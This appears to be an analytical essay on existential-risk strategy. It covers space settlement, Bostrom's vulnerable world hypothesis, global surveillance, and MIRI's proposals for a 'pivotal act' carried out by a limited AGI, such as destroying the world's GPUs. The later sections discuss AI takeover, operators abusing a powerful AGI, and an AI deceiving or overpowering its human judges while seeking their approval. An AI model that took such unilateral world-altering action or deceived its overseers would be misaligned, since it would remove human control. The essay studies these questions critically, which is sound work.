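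This answers the asteroid scenario fairly well, but settlers could use nuclear weapons instead. Deudney compares a settled solar system to "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs". The forum essay on settlement replies that distance would make war difficult and give people fewer reasons to fight. Deudney also mentions giant lasers, but one estimate cited in the essay's comments is that they would be effective only within about one light-second against a target that can react. Mars never comes closer to Earth than about 180 light-seconds. Nobody has experience of politics over such distances, and The Space Review concedes that we can't say whether settlement would make war more or less likely.

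The Space Review also accepts that more settlements would mean more unforeseen dangers, but argues that it would take a much bigger one to destroy them all. This is true of most disasters. It isn't true of a technology that could destroy every world from any one of them. If each settlement has a chance q of creating one in a given century, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each world independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing, and one failure is enough to end humanity, the risk is 0.1 per cent with one world and 9.5 per cent with a hundred. More settlements therefore increase the risk from dangers such as a misaligned superintelligence that could spread between worlds. They reduce the risk from disasters that would end humanity only if every world failed.

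A review in The New Atlantis calls each of Deudney's arguments strong, but its criticism is that together they would make almost any choice look unacceptably risky, including staying at home. This criticism seems fair over millions of years, when asteroids matter a great deal. Over the next few centuries, however, natural risks are small enough that waiting to settle space would add little risk. Waiting might also give humanity time to think about how to share space. *Beyond Existential Risk* proposes a temporary ban on settling or acquiring territory there, so that the first to arrive can't fix who owns it beforehand.

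### What all three routes need

Civilisation has to survive long enough for any of these routes to work. Suppose that each century brings a 20 per cent chance of existential catastrophe and a 10 per cent chance of reaching lasting safety, until one of them happens. Safety comes first one time in three. If the chance of reaching safety is 2 per cent per century, as it might be for settlements around other stars, safety comes first one time in eleven. Anyone who shares Shulman's better-than-even odds must think that humanity will usually reach safety before catastrophe, or that the danger is much lower than 20 per cent.

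AI might help people design vaccines and find weaknesses in their defences, but Nielsen fears that superintelligence would discover new threats ten or a hundred times faster than people do. Society would still have to install filters and negotiate treaties, and he expects much of that work to move only as fast as institutions do. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, thirteen years after scientists identified the danger from CFCs. If dangerous discoveries came ten times faster, thirteen years would bring as many as 130 years do now.

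People learned to manage fire, aircraft and CFCs by making mistakes and correcting them, which works only while no single mistake is fatal. A misaligned superintelligence could make all three routes fail at once if it could take over institutions, overcome defences built against human attackers, and reach any settlements that depended on Earth.

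## Worldwide policing and governance of dangerous technology

Filters, vaccines and distant settlements protect people after somebody has made something dangerous, which may be too late for some technologies. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is about such technologies. He concludes that general protection against them would take far more surveillance and far stronger global governance than the world has now.

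### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left the semi-anarchic default condition. In the urn metaphor, the urn of inventions contains at least one black ball, and people keep drawing balls and can't put them back. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing a black ball so far through luck, not careful technology policy.

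The three features of that condition are limited policing, limited global governance and diverse motives. To meet Bostrom's standard for policing, states would have to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose. At present they can't even prevent every murder. Global governance would have to make states cooperate reliably when their vital security interests are at stake. The diverse motives include those of the few people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual".

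No disaster of the twentieth century reached Bostrom's threshold for devastation, which is 15 per cent of humanity dead or global GDP more than halved for over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share. The Great Depression cut world GDP by about 15 per cent at most, and the economy recovered most of the loss within a few years. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when the danger would be bad enough to justify drastic remedies. Even people who distrust surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

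Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but says that it supports stronger policing and governance roughly in proportion to its probability.

That probability is hard to estimate. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology people might ever invent. The rough opposite, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, is that even in the default condition, people are extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable. Nielsen believed this for most of his life, and thinks many technology enthusiasts take it for granted.

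The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical of the danger. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that he had not seen a data series showing that small groups can do more damage over time with guns, germs, planes or hacking. He quoted Anders Sandberg, who found that the lethality of weapons grew faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles are about equally lethal per dollar.

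This is a good reply to anyone who sees a steady trend towards easier destruction, but it matters less to Bostrom's argument, because a single discovery could be a black ball without any trend leading up to it. Nielsen cites Admiral William Leahy, the chief of staff of the American armed forces, who said as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off.

### Easy nukes

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines that Szilard also found that glass, metal and a battery are enough to build a nuclear bomb.

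Szilard would want to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have to tell them why, which would spread the idea. If he kept quiet, somebody else would discover it. If he convinced the American government to ban nuclear physics, the government couldn't explain the ban in public, and some of the physicists who lost their jobs would work out the reason. Spies would carry the secret abroad, or foreign scientists would find it themselves.

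The government could try to remove the materials instead. Civilisation can't do without metal, but police could confiscate glass and batteries, and the public would probably support this after a few cities had been destroyed. Some people would hide what they had. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, many more cities are ruined, and there are informers, constant police raids and execution on the spot for possessing glass. In his pessimistic scenario, law and order break down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

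No single bomber in this story can destroy civilisation. It is enough that a few hundred people, acting separately, would each destroy a city.

Physics rules out this particular bomb, but a cheap one isn't an absurd idea. Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity, so energy isn't what makes nuclear weapons expensive. He also argues that the fact that no easy recipe for disaster has arisen naturally doesn't show that none exists, because random processes try only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas people who understand the science can search for the dangerous ones directly.

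Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Nobody there has ever seen a fire. Then chemists learn to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, and the sand catches fire. Burning magnesium can take oxygen out of carbon dioxide, so the fire keeps burning and spreads across the planet. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations, but the example shows how a world could be vulnerable for a long time without anyone suspecting it.

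### Four types of vulnerability

Easy nukes are only one way for a technology to devastate civilisation. Bostrom describes four, and they need different remedies.

| Type | How it leads to devastation | Example | What would stabilise it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Destruction is so easy that the few people who want it can cause it | Easy nukes | Policing that stops attempts before they succeed |
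| 2a | Powerful actors can cause devastation and have incentives to do so | A nuclear standoff in which whoever strikes first is safe | An authority able to make states disarm |
| 2b | A great many people gain from doing slight damage, which adds up | A much more sensitive climate, which warms by 15 or 20°C | Governance that makes every state limit emissions |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and well-meaning people go ahead with it | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into "strange matter" | More caution and better risk assessment by everyone able to use it |

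A Type 1 vulnerability depends on the combination of how easy a technology is to use and how destructive it is. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if they could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be gone within a few years. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

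In a nuclear standoff, each side may attack because it fears that the other is about to, even if neither wants a war. Bostrom suggests that a race to build superintelligence could have a similar structure, since a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

Hidden dangers are the hardest for policing or governance to prevent, because even perfectly coordinated people would go ahead without knowing about them. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing. Scientists had also calculated, before the first nuclear test, that the explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, and that calculation happened to be right.

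### Milder remedies

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He thinks the first two could help but would leave large gaps.

Halting all invention would be a catastrophe in itself, but people can slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Bostrom calls this differential technological development. For example, researchers could stop working on laser isotope separation, which might make nuclear energy slightly cheaper but would also make it easier to enrich uranium for bombs. This approach gives people more time, but it doesn't solve the problem if defence remains harder than attack however far technology advances.

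Changing people's motives does little against Type 1. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause devastation (the "apocalyptic residual") would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows even roughly how many of them it would take. For example, suppose a million people are willing, and the number needed is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on up to a million. Halving the number of willing people then helps only if more than 500,000 were needed, which has about a 5 per cent chance.

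Greater altruism would similarly do little to prevent Type 2b disasters. Bostrom guesses that half the world would do something slightly harmful to save less than 1 per cent of their income. If people became twice as altruistic, so that it took a gain of 2 per cent to tempt them instead of 1, they would avoid disaster only where the gain was between 1 and 2 per cent. Better motives could help much more in a nuclear standoff, where only a few governments would have to become as peaceful towards each other as Finland and Sweden are.

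Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that Bostrom is too pessimistic about steering technology. Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn makes it look random, but engineers build new technologies out of existing ones in steps they can explain. People could therefore map which inventions lead to which, identify the catastrophic ones (the black balls) in advance and avoid developing them. Similarly, a mechanic with a rough mental map of a car can find which of its thousands of parts has failed, even though the driver has no idea.

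Bostrom partly allows for this when he suggests that balls might have textures that hint at their colour. The comparison with a mechanic also seems too hopeful, since mechanics have seen many cars break down but nobody has watched an invention destroy its civilisation. A good map would also show everyone which inventions are black balls. Bostrom warns that risk assessment can spread dangerous information, and Nielsen thinks that early warnings about AI inspired some of the people who founded the leading AI companies.

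### Watching everyone and overruling states

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing could look like. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the recordings as they come in and sends anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or a police unit. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and AI monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, which is less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

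Worldwide policing would have to be extremely reliable. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would try to cause mass destruction whatever the punishment. He calls this group the "apocalyptic residual". If police stopped 99.9 per cent of them, about eight would still succeed. The world could survive if each of the eight destroyed a city, but a single release of the wrong pathogen could kill billions. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

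If a single release could kill billions, every country would have to prevent it, so policing would need an authority above states that could make them all comply. Bostrom compares a state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, to a failed state that harbours pirates. Surveillance at home might also make wars between states worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda.

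In theory, global governance would make the nuclear standoff easy to resolve. A global authority would order every state to dismantle its weapons and would send inspectors, or it might keep its own arsenal in case a state cheated. Bostrom thinks strong policing and governance together would stabilise most vulnerabilities, but he concedes that either could also increase the danger, for instance if leaders with more surveillance powers took more foolish risks.

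Governments may fail to respond adequately if they wait until a black ball appears. They spent over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons and achieved only limited disarmament, even though everyone recognised the danger of nuclear war. The warning could also be much shorter next time. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill millions. A surveillance system that takes years to build would then come too late. Bostrom considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because the system would be ready for anyone who wanted to use it to impose totalitarian rule.

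### Targeted measures

Societies can guard against particular technologies without watching everyone. For biology, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of laboratories buying their own synthesis machines. Governments could also require background checks for staff in some laboratories, license amateur genetic engineering, and track important materials and equipment.

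These measures work best while a dangerous technique still needs rare skills or equipment. That might be true for several years after its discovery, which would give people time to prepare more lasting protection. But they don't help with a black ball from a field that nobody thought to regulate, or with one that anybody can make at home.

Bostrom thinks it might be prudent to begin with targeted measures. These seem sensible even for someone who doubts the hypothesis, because they cost much less than universal surveillance and would also help against more ordinary disasters. Whether they are enough depends on whether any black ball is both easy to use and hard to defend against.

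### The liberal reply

*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the EA Forum, defends political liberty and rapid technological progress even if some technologies are "black balls", which by default destroy the civilization that invents them. It argues mainly that dangerous technologies have antidotes, such as vaccines for engineered viruses. If people develop many technologies at once, the antidote is more likely to arrive before the danger or together with it.

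If an urn of 100 balls contains one black ball and one antidote, and people draw the balls one at a time, the black ball comes out before the antidote half the time. If they draw ten at a time, there is a 1 in 11 chance that both come out together, so the black ball comes out first about 45 per cent of the time. Larger draws help, but not by much unless they include a large part of the urn.

A commenter objected that an antidote has to be deployed as well as discovered. Someone can release a virus once in one place, while a vaccine may have to reach billions of people. The author replied that an antidote could mean something cheap and powerful enough to counter the danger if both appear together. Under that definition the argument is valid, but it assumes that every black ball has such an antidote, which Bostrom doubts.

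Commenters also complained that the essay presents Bostrom as recommending a global surveillance state. The author admitted that some of the wording was sloppy, but pointed out that Bostrom does say a general ability to deal with easy mass destruction would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". But Bostrom is describing what general protection would require, and he doesn't say whether it would be worth having.

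The essay's more persuasive argument is that states often fail to do what is good for everyone, even when they could, because they lack the incentive. Economists have known for centuries that farm subsidies are wasteful, but almost every country has them because they benefit a small, politically active group. A state that watched everybody wouldn't need to stop pandemics to stay in power, and might even create them. The author therefore thinks a panopticon would probably do more harm than good, even if we care only about existential risk.

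### When the protection becomes the danger

Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance and world government, because he considers them well known. Hanson objects that someone who looks for new benefits of strong governance should look equally hard for new costs. He also worries that "bad cases make bad law". It may be very hard to weigh an extreme, unlikely scenario that favours more governance against another that favours less.

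Some of these drawbacks apply especially to a government with no rivals. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that totalitarian states are hard to sustain alongside free ones because, to avoid falling behind, they have to let their future leaders see the outside world, and those leaders may then lose faith in the regime. Caplan therefore thinks movement towards world government is the great political danger. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that nobody could escape bad policies by moving to another country.

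Hanson had worried that a world government might decay, destroy civilisation or prevent people from settling space. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, a later Overcoming Bias post, he decided that the most worrying world government would be one that competently pursued the wrong goals. It might be very good at pleasing its residents and preventing rivals from emerging while humanity shrank comfortably towards extinction.

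Readers in another discussion on Overcoming Bias replied that war between nations is the main cause of mass destruction, and that disarmament requires a world government. This is a fair point about nuclear war, but a world government would still have to arm whoever enforced its decisions, and a civil war could be fought with the same weapons.

Ćirković fears that surveillance could also create more people who want to destroy civilisation. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who watches Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. More surveillance would lead to more oppression, which would radicalise more people, which would seem to justify still more surveillance. A novel is weak evidence for how often this happens. Bostrom's reasoning about motives also applies to increases in the apocalyptic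 residual. Doubling it would raise the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, though oppression would be a serious harm even without this effect.

Nielsen asks whether someone could design surveillance that protected liberty. He is surprised by how little harm companies such as Apple have done to individuals, given that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens. Past surveillance systems usually served a regime and had little outside oversight, so he thinks there are many improvements to try. He is aiming for what he calls "provably beneficial surveillance", though he doesn't yet know how to build it. Such a system would have very strong guarantees that it will detect catastrophic threats and leave people at least as free as they are now.

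Bostrom suggests a system that works only when several independent groups give permission and shows officials only the information they need. He acknowledges that people might subvert it, that its flaws might appear only after years of normal use, and that other governments might copy it without the safeguards. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism if it prevented a worse project from starting during a crisis. This is possible, but people who wanted power could make the same argument.

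It is still unclear how much control would be enough to keep the world stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as an open question how little one country could intervene in others while maintaining stability. It suggests that if a US national project to build advanced AI succeeded, people could leave this question to future superintelligent systems. They would then have to trust those systems, and whoever controlled them, before knowing how much power was needed for stability.

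## Ending the danger with one decisive use of technology

Bostrom's remedies need states to cooperate, or an authority strong enough to force them to. MIRI (2024) wrote in a strategy update that for years it had thought an enforceable agreement on AGI so hard to achieve that it put more hope in a technical solution. Under this plan, the first people to build a safe AGI would use it for one task, large enough to stop anyone else from destroying the world with an unsafe AGI.

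### Working backwards from the goal

In its 2017 appeal for donations, MIRI reasoned backwards from a good long-run future until it reached something people could already work on. In that order, the world would need:

1. A stable period, so that nobody has to decide the long-run future in haste.
2. Before that, an end to the acute risk period, which would otherwise force people to hurry.
3. A technology that can end the acute risk. MIRI thought several future technologies might do.
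4. An AGI to develop that technology. MIRI expected AGI to arrive before anything else that could end the danger. The AGI would only have to carry out a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks.
5. Alignment of that AGI, which should have no more abilities than the tasks require. Each extra ability gives developers something else to align.
6. A project far enough ahead of its rivals to spend a long time on safety.
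7. Developers who understand their system while they are building it, including which problems each part is solving and how the parts interact. Security engineers can give a simple account of why a well-built program has no unforeseen weaknesses, and MIRI wanted something similar for AGI.
8. Researchers who deliberately choose kinds of AGI that people can understand and align. MIRI expected that most other kinds would take years to align afterwards, which could use up the project's whole lead.

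The project would also need tight secrecy, enough money, and what MIRI called trustworthy command and a commitment to the common good. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, explains the last two. Everyone in charge would have to know how difficult and dangerous alignment is, and managers without technical expertise would have to accept it if the technical leaders decided to delete the code. The project would have to be humble about morality and not rush to carry out every idea that sounded good. In 2017, MIRI believed no existing project met all its conditions.

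Bensinger wrote the clarifications because readers had misunderstood two things. The list was a forecast of the most likely path to a good outcome, but some readers thought it was MIRI's own plan to build an AGI. MIRI was working only on the last item. MIRI used "minimal aligned AGI" to mean an aligned AGI with minimal capability, but others read it as "minimally aligned AGI" and thought MIRI wanted developers to do as little alignment work as possible. MIRI wanted developers to work extremely hard on safety, give the system as few abilities as possible, and design it to fail safely even if it turned out much cleverer than they intended.

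A forecast that assumes success isn't an estimate of how likely success is, and it may not even describe most good outcomes. If each of the eight items is 90 per cent likely, given a good outcome and the items before it, all eight would be present in only 43 per cent of good outcomes. MIRI acknowledged in a footnote that there were other paths, less likely but still worth some of the world's effort.

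### What counts as a pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, calls the decisive step a pivotal act. *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a website where he explained alignment ideas, defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The entry warns that researchers will be tempted to stretch the term to cover whatever they are already doing.

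An AI that only checks whether certain mathematical statements have proofs might be very safe, but it would leave the danger much the same. Arguably it would help alignment by helping mathematics, but only as one small contribution among many. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, wouldn't end the danger either.

Arbital compares the situation to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences. A red ace is a good outcome, a black ace is a catastrophe, and dealing continues until an ace appears. Raising the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal, even though the game continues. Slowing the dealing by 1 per cent would not be, and neither would raising the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent, though that would be highly desirable. But forty improvements of that size would raise the chance to 90 per cent, so the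 definition of a pivotal act doesn't by itself rule out reaching safety in many small steps.

*“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a 2022 forum post, complains that people had begun to use the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. Bensinger replied that a delay can qualify if somebody has a plan for using it. Six years is enough if the plan needs six years, but without a plan the delay has to last as long as people turn out to need.

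Yudkowsky thinks somebody must act because restraint by the leading developer won't last. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he predicts that two years after one developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to, followed by weaker and weaker ones. If each of the six had an independent 10 per cent chance of building a fatal system, there would be a 47 per cent chance that at least one did.

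Some proposed acts would directly stop other developers. Yudkowsky's usual example is an AGI that releases microscopic machines to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He uses it to show how large and how far outside normal politics an act would have to be, not to recommend it. It would also be a poor choice for a first AGI, because machines operating worldwide could go wrong in too many ways.

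Other acts would make people better at solving the problem. One is whole-brain emulation, or uploading, in which a computer would run a detailed copy of a human brain. In Arbital's example, an AGI develops the brain scanner and uploads fifty researchers, who then think 10,000 times faster than normal and could do 27 years of work on alignment in a day. They might still fail, but they would have a large speed advantage over the rest of the world. Greatly enhancing the intelligence of living people could also qualify, if the best of them became significantly smarter than anyone alive now.

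When Bensinger thinks of pivotal acts, he usually has in mind emulating human researchers, partly because this needn't involve physically interfering with anyone. The uploaded researchers might persuade other developers to stop if they finished their work soon enough. Otherwise, somebody might still have to use force.

Arbital lists a world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies as only a borderline case. Such a government could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AGI for a long time, but it wouldn't by itself bring anyone closer to building a safe one.

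### Why not give the first AGI ideal values?

An AGI that carries out one limited task and stops would leave most of the future undecided. A more ambitious project would give the first AGI humanity's ideal values and let it act on them. Yudkowsky calls his version of this goal coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and reasoned better. Bostrom uses the term "sovereign" for an AI that independently pursues long-term goals.

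Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives several reasons to expect a limited task to be safer. The AGI can ask its operators questions before and during the work. It needs only enough power for the task, whereas a sovereign would presumably make itself as capable as it could. The task also has an end, after which more effort achieves nothing. Developers would have to describe only that task, which should be easier than describing everything people value. *Task-directed AGI* says this might turn an "impossibly difficult" problem into an "insanely difficult" one.

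Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *Minimality principle* that the first AGI should carry out whichever plan requires the least dangerous thinking, even if another plan looks less drastic. By this standard, an alarming engineering project could be safer than a gentle persuasion campaign, because it might not require the AGI to understand people. Developers could also have the AGI search for solutions within one field at a time and get permission before searching across all of them.

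Some evidence suggests that people are bad at noticing mistakes in a proposed set of ideal values. One published version of CEV gave extra influence to people who want to hurt others, and the most influence to those who want to hurt everyone else as much as possible. The 2024 forum essay *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* points out that nobody noticed this for many years, although the proposal was fairly prominent. If someone had built a sovereign with that goal, the result could have been much worse than extinction.

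Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that asking for instructions makes an AGI much safer. In a discussion below the Arbital entry, he imagined an AI that usually predicts what its operators would tell it to do and only occasionally asks them. This AI would be far faster than one that waits for people to make every decision, and could do worse only when it predicted wrongly. Christiano expected most of these errors to be harmless, because an AI doesn't need a subtle understanding of ethics to know that its operators don't want to die.

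Yudkowsky replied that Christiano was assuming the hard part had been solved. An AI that searches hard for plans its operators would approve might find one that they would approve by mistake and that might kill them. He thought it more likely than not that a limited AGI would be much easier to build than a sovereign. A later essay, *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, also favours the more modest goal, arguing that people could work with an obedient AGI to keep it aligned as it became smarter, without first specifying human values precisely.

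### Specifying "no side effects"

Alignment researchers often discuss the limited option by asking whether people could safely get an AGI to put two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to their cells. Bensinger thinks that preventing everyone from destroying the world with AGI is a task of similar kind and difficulty, and far easier than CEV.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, objected that it might be the other way round. She considers an agent's utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent wants it, a natural concept, and expects it to have a fairly short mathematical description. "Put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" is less simple than it sounds, because what counts as "undesirable" depends on a great deal of what people care about.

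Yudkowsky answered that if humans had a utility function and we knew what it was, nobody would need CEV. Developers would have to learn what people want while their systems were still too weak to be dangerous, then rely on the result in a much more intelligent system that was considering options nobody had seen. They couldn't ask human judges to check its conclusions, because it could deceive the judges or take them apart. Kosoy thought an AI might avoid this problem by working out which minds existed before anyone switched it on and inferring what they wanted, because nothing it later did to people would change the answer.

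Bensinger accepted that a limited task might be harder to specify. His main argument was that developers would have at most a few years after the first AGI before somebody destroyed the world with another one, and he didn't believe they could implement CEV that quickly. Kosoy hoped that researchers would understand alignment well before anyone could build AGI, which would make the deadline matter less.

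Bensinger also suggested avoiding the word "undesirable" by building an AGI that thinks only about one small volume of space. Another participant objected that a system building advanced machinery in a cubic metre, with no concern for anything outside, might release as much heat as a nuclear bomb. Bensinger replied that he had a much weaker system in mind, perhaps in Antarctica or on the Moon. Its operators could watch for heat and toxic waste, which would be much easier to guard against than harm from an AGI planning how to affect the outside world.

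Kosoy seems right that people can't define harmful side effects without saying something about their values. But a cautious AGI may not need a complete definition. It could avoid unnecessary changes and ask about any large effects it expected, even if many of its questions were pointless. This approach would help less with a pivotal act than with the strawberry task, because a pivotal act has to have enormous effects. The operators would need to judge which of those effects were acceptable, possibly in little time.

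### What the act would leave behind

Destroying every GPU wouldn't remove the knowledge of how to make more, and Wei Dai expects that everyone would start building new ones the next day. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* argues that a pivotal act may not be enough unless an aligned superintelligence enforces it indefinitely. In Bostrom's terms, the world would still be vulnerable, and somebody would have to keep it stabilised.

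If uploaded researchers solved alignment and then made the world safe in some lasting way, permanent enforcement could be avoided. Either somebody would have to hold back the other developers until then, or the uploaded researchers would have to finish before the other developers did.

How long that takes depends on the gap between the first AGI that can perform a pivotal act and the first that people can trust with much more. According to a comment on the essay about regulation, the idea of a pivotal act comes from expecting this gap to be long. If it is short, people could soon use trustworthy AI to build a large civilisation with good defences. That civilisation would probably discover any remaining black ball before a small group did, and could enforce a ban on it.

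During the gap, somebody would control an extremely powerful AGI. Arbital says that the makers of a sovereign are tempted to abuse their position mainly while they are building it, whereas the operators of a task-directed AGI are tempted for as long as they use it. This is a state risk, meaning that it accumulates for as long as the situation lasts. If the chance of abuse were 1 per cent each year, it would be 26 per cent over 30 years. One critic told Bensinger that his aim amounted to an AI that could take over the world without killing anyone, and that whoever controlled it would become a kind of world government.

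Bensinger agreed that the danger of abuse was serious, whether a company, a government or an international body was in charge, but thought risking it was better than letting everyone die. He also argued that launching an AGI with ideal values takes control of the future just as much, and leaves less time to decide what to do with it. This is a reasonable case for preferring a limited task to a sovereign AGI, but it leaves open what would make the operators give up their power, which many people would want to know before anyone acted.

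Even honest operators might rush into the next step. *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* describes a limited AI that uploads a group of enhanced humans and permanently removes every outside threat, so that they can study what to do next for as long as they like. They have enhanced themselves in stages, and the newest members realise that the process has changed their values. The others may vote to exclude them if they find out, so the newest members have a reason to push for the immediate launch of a sovereign AI, using a proposal that nobody has properly checked. They may also be the most persuasive people in the group.

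Ordinary politics could also create pressure to launch early. Suppose launching a sovereign requires two-thirds of the vote in a referendum, and the party in favour has enough support now but loses some every year. If its members don't launch soon, they may never be able to. So a stable period needs rules that remove the advantage of acting first, as well as protection from outside rivals.

### MIRI loses confidence

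MIRI's leaders no longer expect anyone to solve alignment in time to carry out such a plan. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the research programme MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". A year later Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI judged it very unlikely that alignment research would advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. Language models such as GPT-4 had been more impressive than some of its staff expected, so less time seemed to be left.

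MIRI had also become less pessimistic about governments, because politicians and the public had taken the danger of extinction more seriously in 2023 than it had expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that its new priority was to persuade governments to halt development of the most advanced AI for a very long time. By December, MIRI (2024) was saying that an extinction-scale catastrophe was extremely likely without such a halt.

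MIRI still wants the acute risk period to end before anyone decides the long-run future, but it no longer expects an aligned AGI to end it. Yudkowsky and Soares now think humanity shouldn't attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence. They would rather people enhanced human intelligence first, for example through uploading, and left alignment to the smarter humans. Enhancement was one of the original intermediate steps, but people would now have to achieve it without an AGI's help.

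Some readers of the strategy update thought MIRI was giving up too soon. One estimated that only ten or twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and pointed out that physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein produced a theory that didn't need it. This is a good reason to keep funding new ideas, but not to let the world's survival depend on having one by a particular date.

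### Was the race ever a good idea?

Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, argues that the plan was bad even given what people knew at the time, rather than a sensible gamble that failed because alignment turned out to be harder than expected. He is mainly criticising MIRI's aim around 2013, which was to build a "Friendly AI", a superintelligence with good values. MIRI only later turned to limited tasks. In a video posted online in 2011, Yudkowsky said that someone had to build a Friendly AI, and that "someone" was his institute.

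Dai makes five criticisms. The plan relied on MIRI's controversial theory of what morality is. A small team could never be confident that it had found every hidden safety problem, so it would either never launch the AI, which made the plan pointless, or launch it recklessly. Success would have given a few people the power to change or destroy the world. Most people would not have trusted them with that power, so they would have had to break widely held ethical rules. The plan also predictably inspired others, including the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, which made it harder for anyone calling for a pause to get attention.

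Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that the last criticism confuses building a Friendly AI with talking about superintelligence. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, first heard of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced him to an investor. MIRI could have done these things without trying to build an AI, and vice versa. Byrnes accepted that the other four problems were very bad, but thought that any group building superintelligence would face them. Defenders of the plan had always considered it terrible, but less terrible than the alternatives.

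Dai instead proposed delaying AI and first producing many more geniuses through cloning or embryo selection. Byrnes objected that today's geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, so a world with more of them might reach the same disaster sooner. The same objection applies to Yudkowsky and Soares's present proposal, unless a halt on AI lasts until the enhanced people have finished their work.

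Others disputed what the plan had been. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, remembered MIRI as mainly doing research, building up a field and trying to improve the judgement of decision-makers. He also saw an enormous difference between trying to take over the world and advising whoever builds AGI to use it for a limited task. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, recalled suggesting there that an AI could earn billions of dollars, and being told that a pivotal act had to be much bigger. She thought it was unclear how far MIRI expected to carry out such an act itself. After talking to them, Dai reworded his essay so that it no longer described the plan as taking over the world.

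Byrnes is right that a bad plan can still be the best one available. Today the race looks worse compared with the alternatives, since MIRI itself prefers an international halt. Whether the race was a mistake in 2013 is a separate question, because far fewer politicians would have listened to a proposal to stop then.

Dai's point about hidden problems also applies to limited tasks. Another commenter said that if a solution had survived thorough checking and its developers had found a moral way to govern its use, they should plausibly go ahead, even in the GPU case. Dai replied that a small team working quickly and in secret can't check its work that thoroughly. Some cryptographic systems turned out to be insecure years after cryptographers published proofs of their security, even though every expert in the field was free to look for mistakes.

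## One decisive act or a process with many actors

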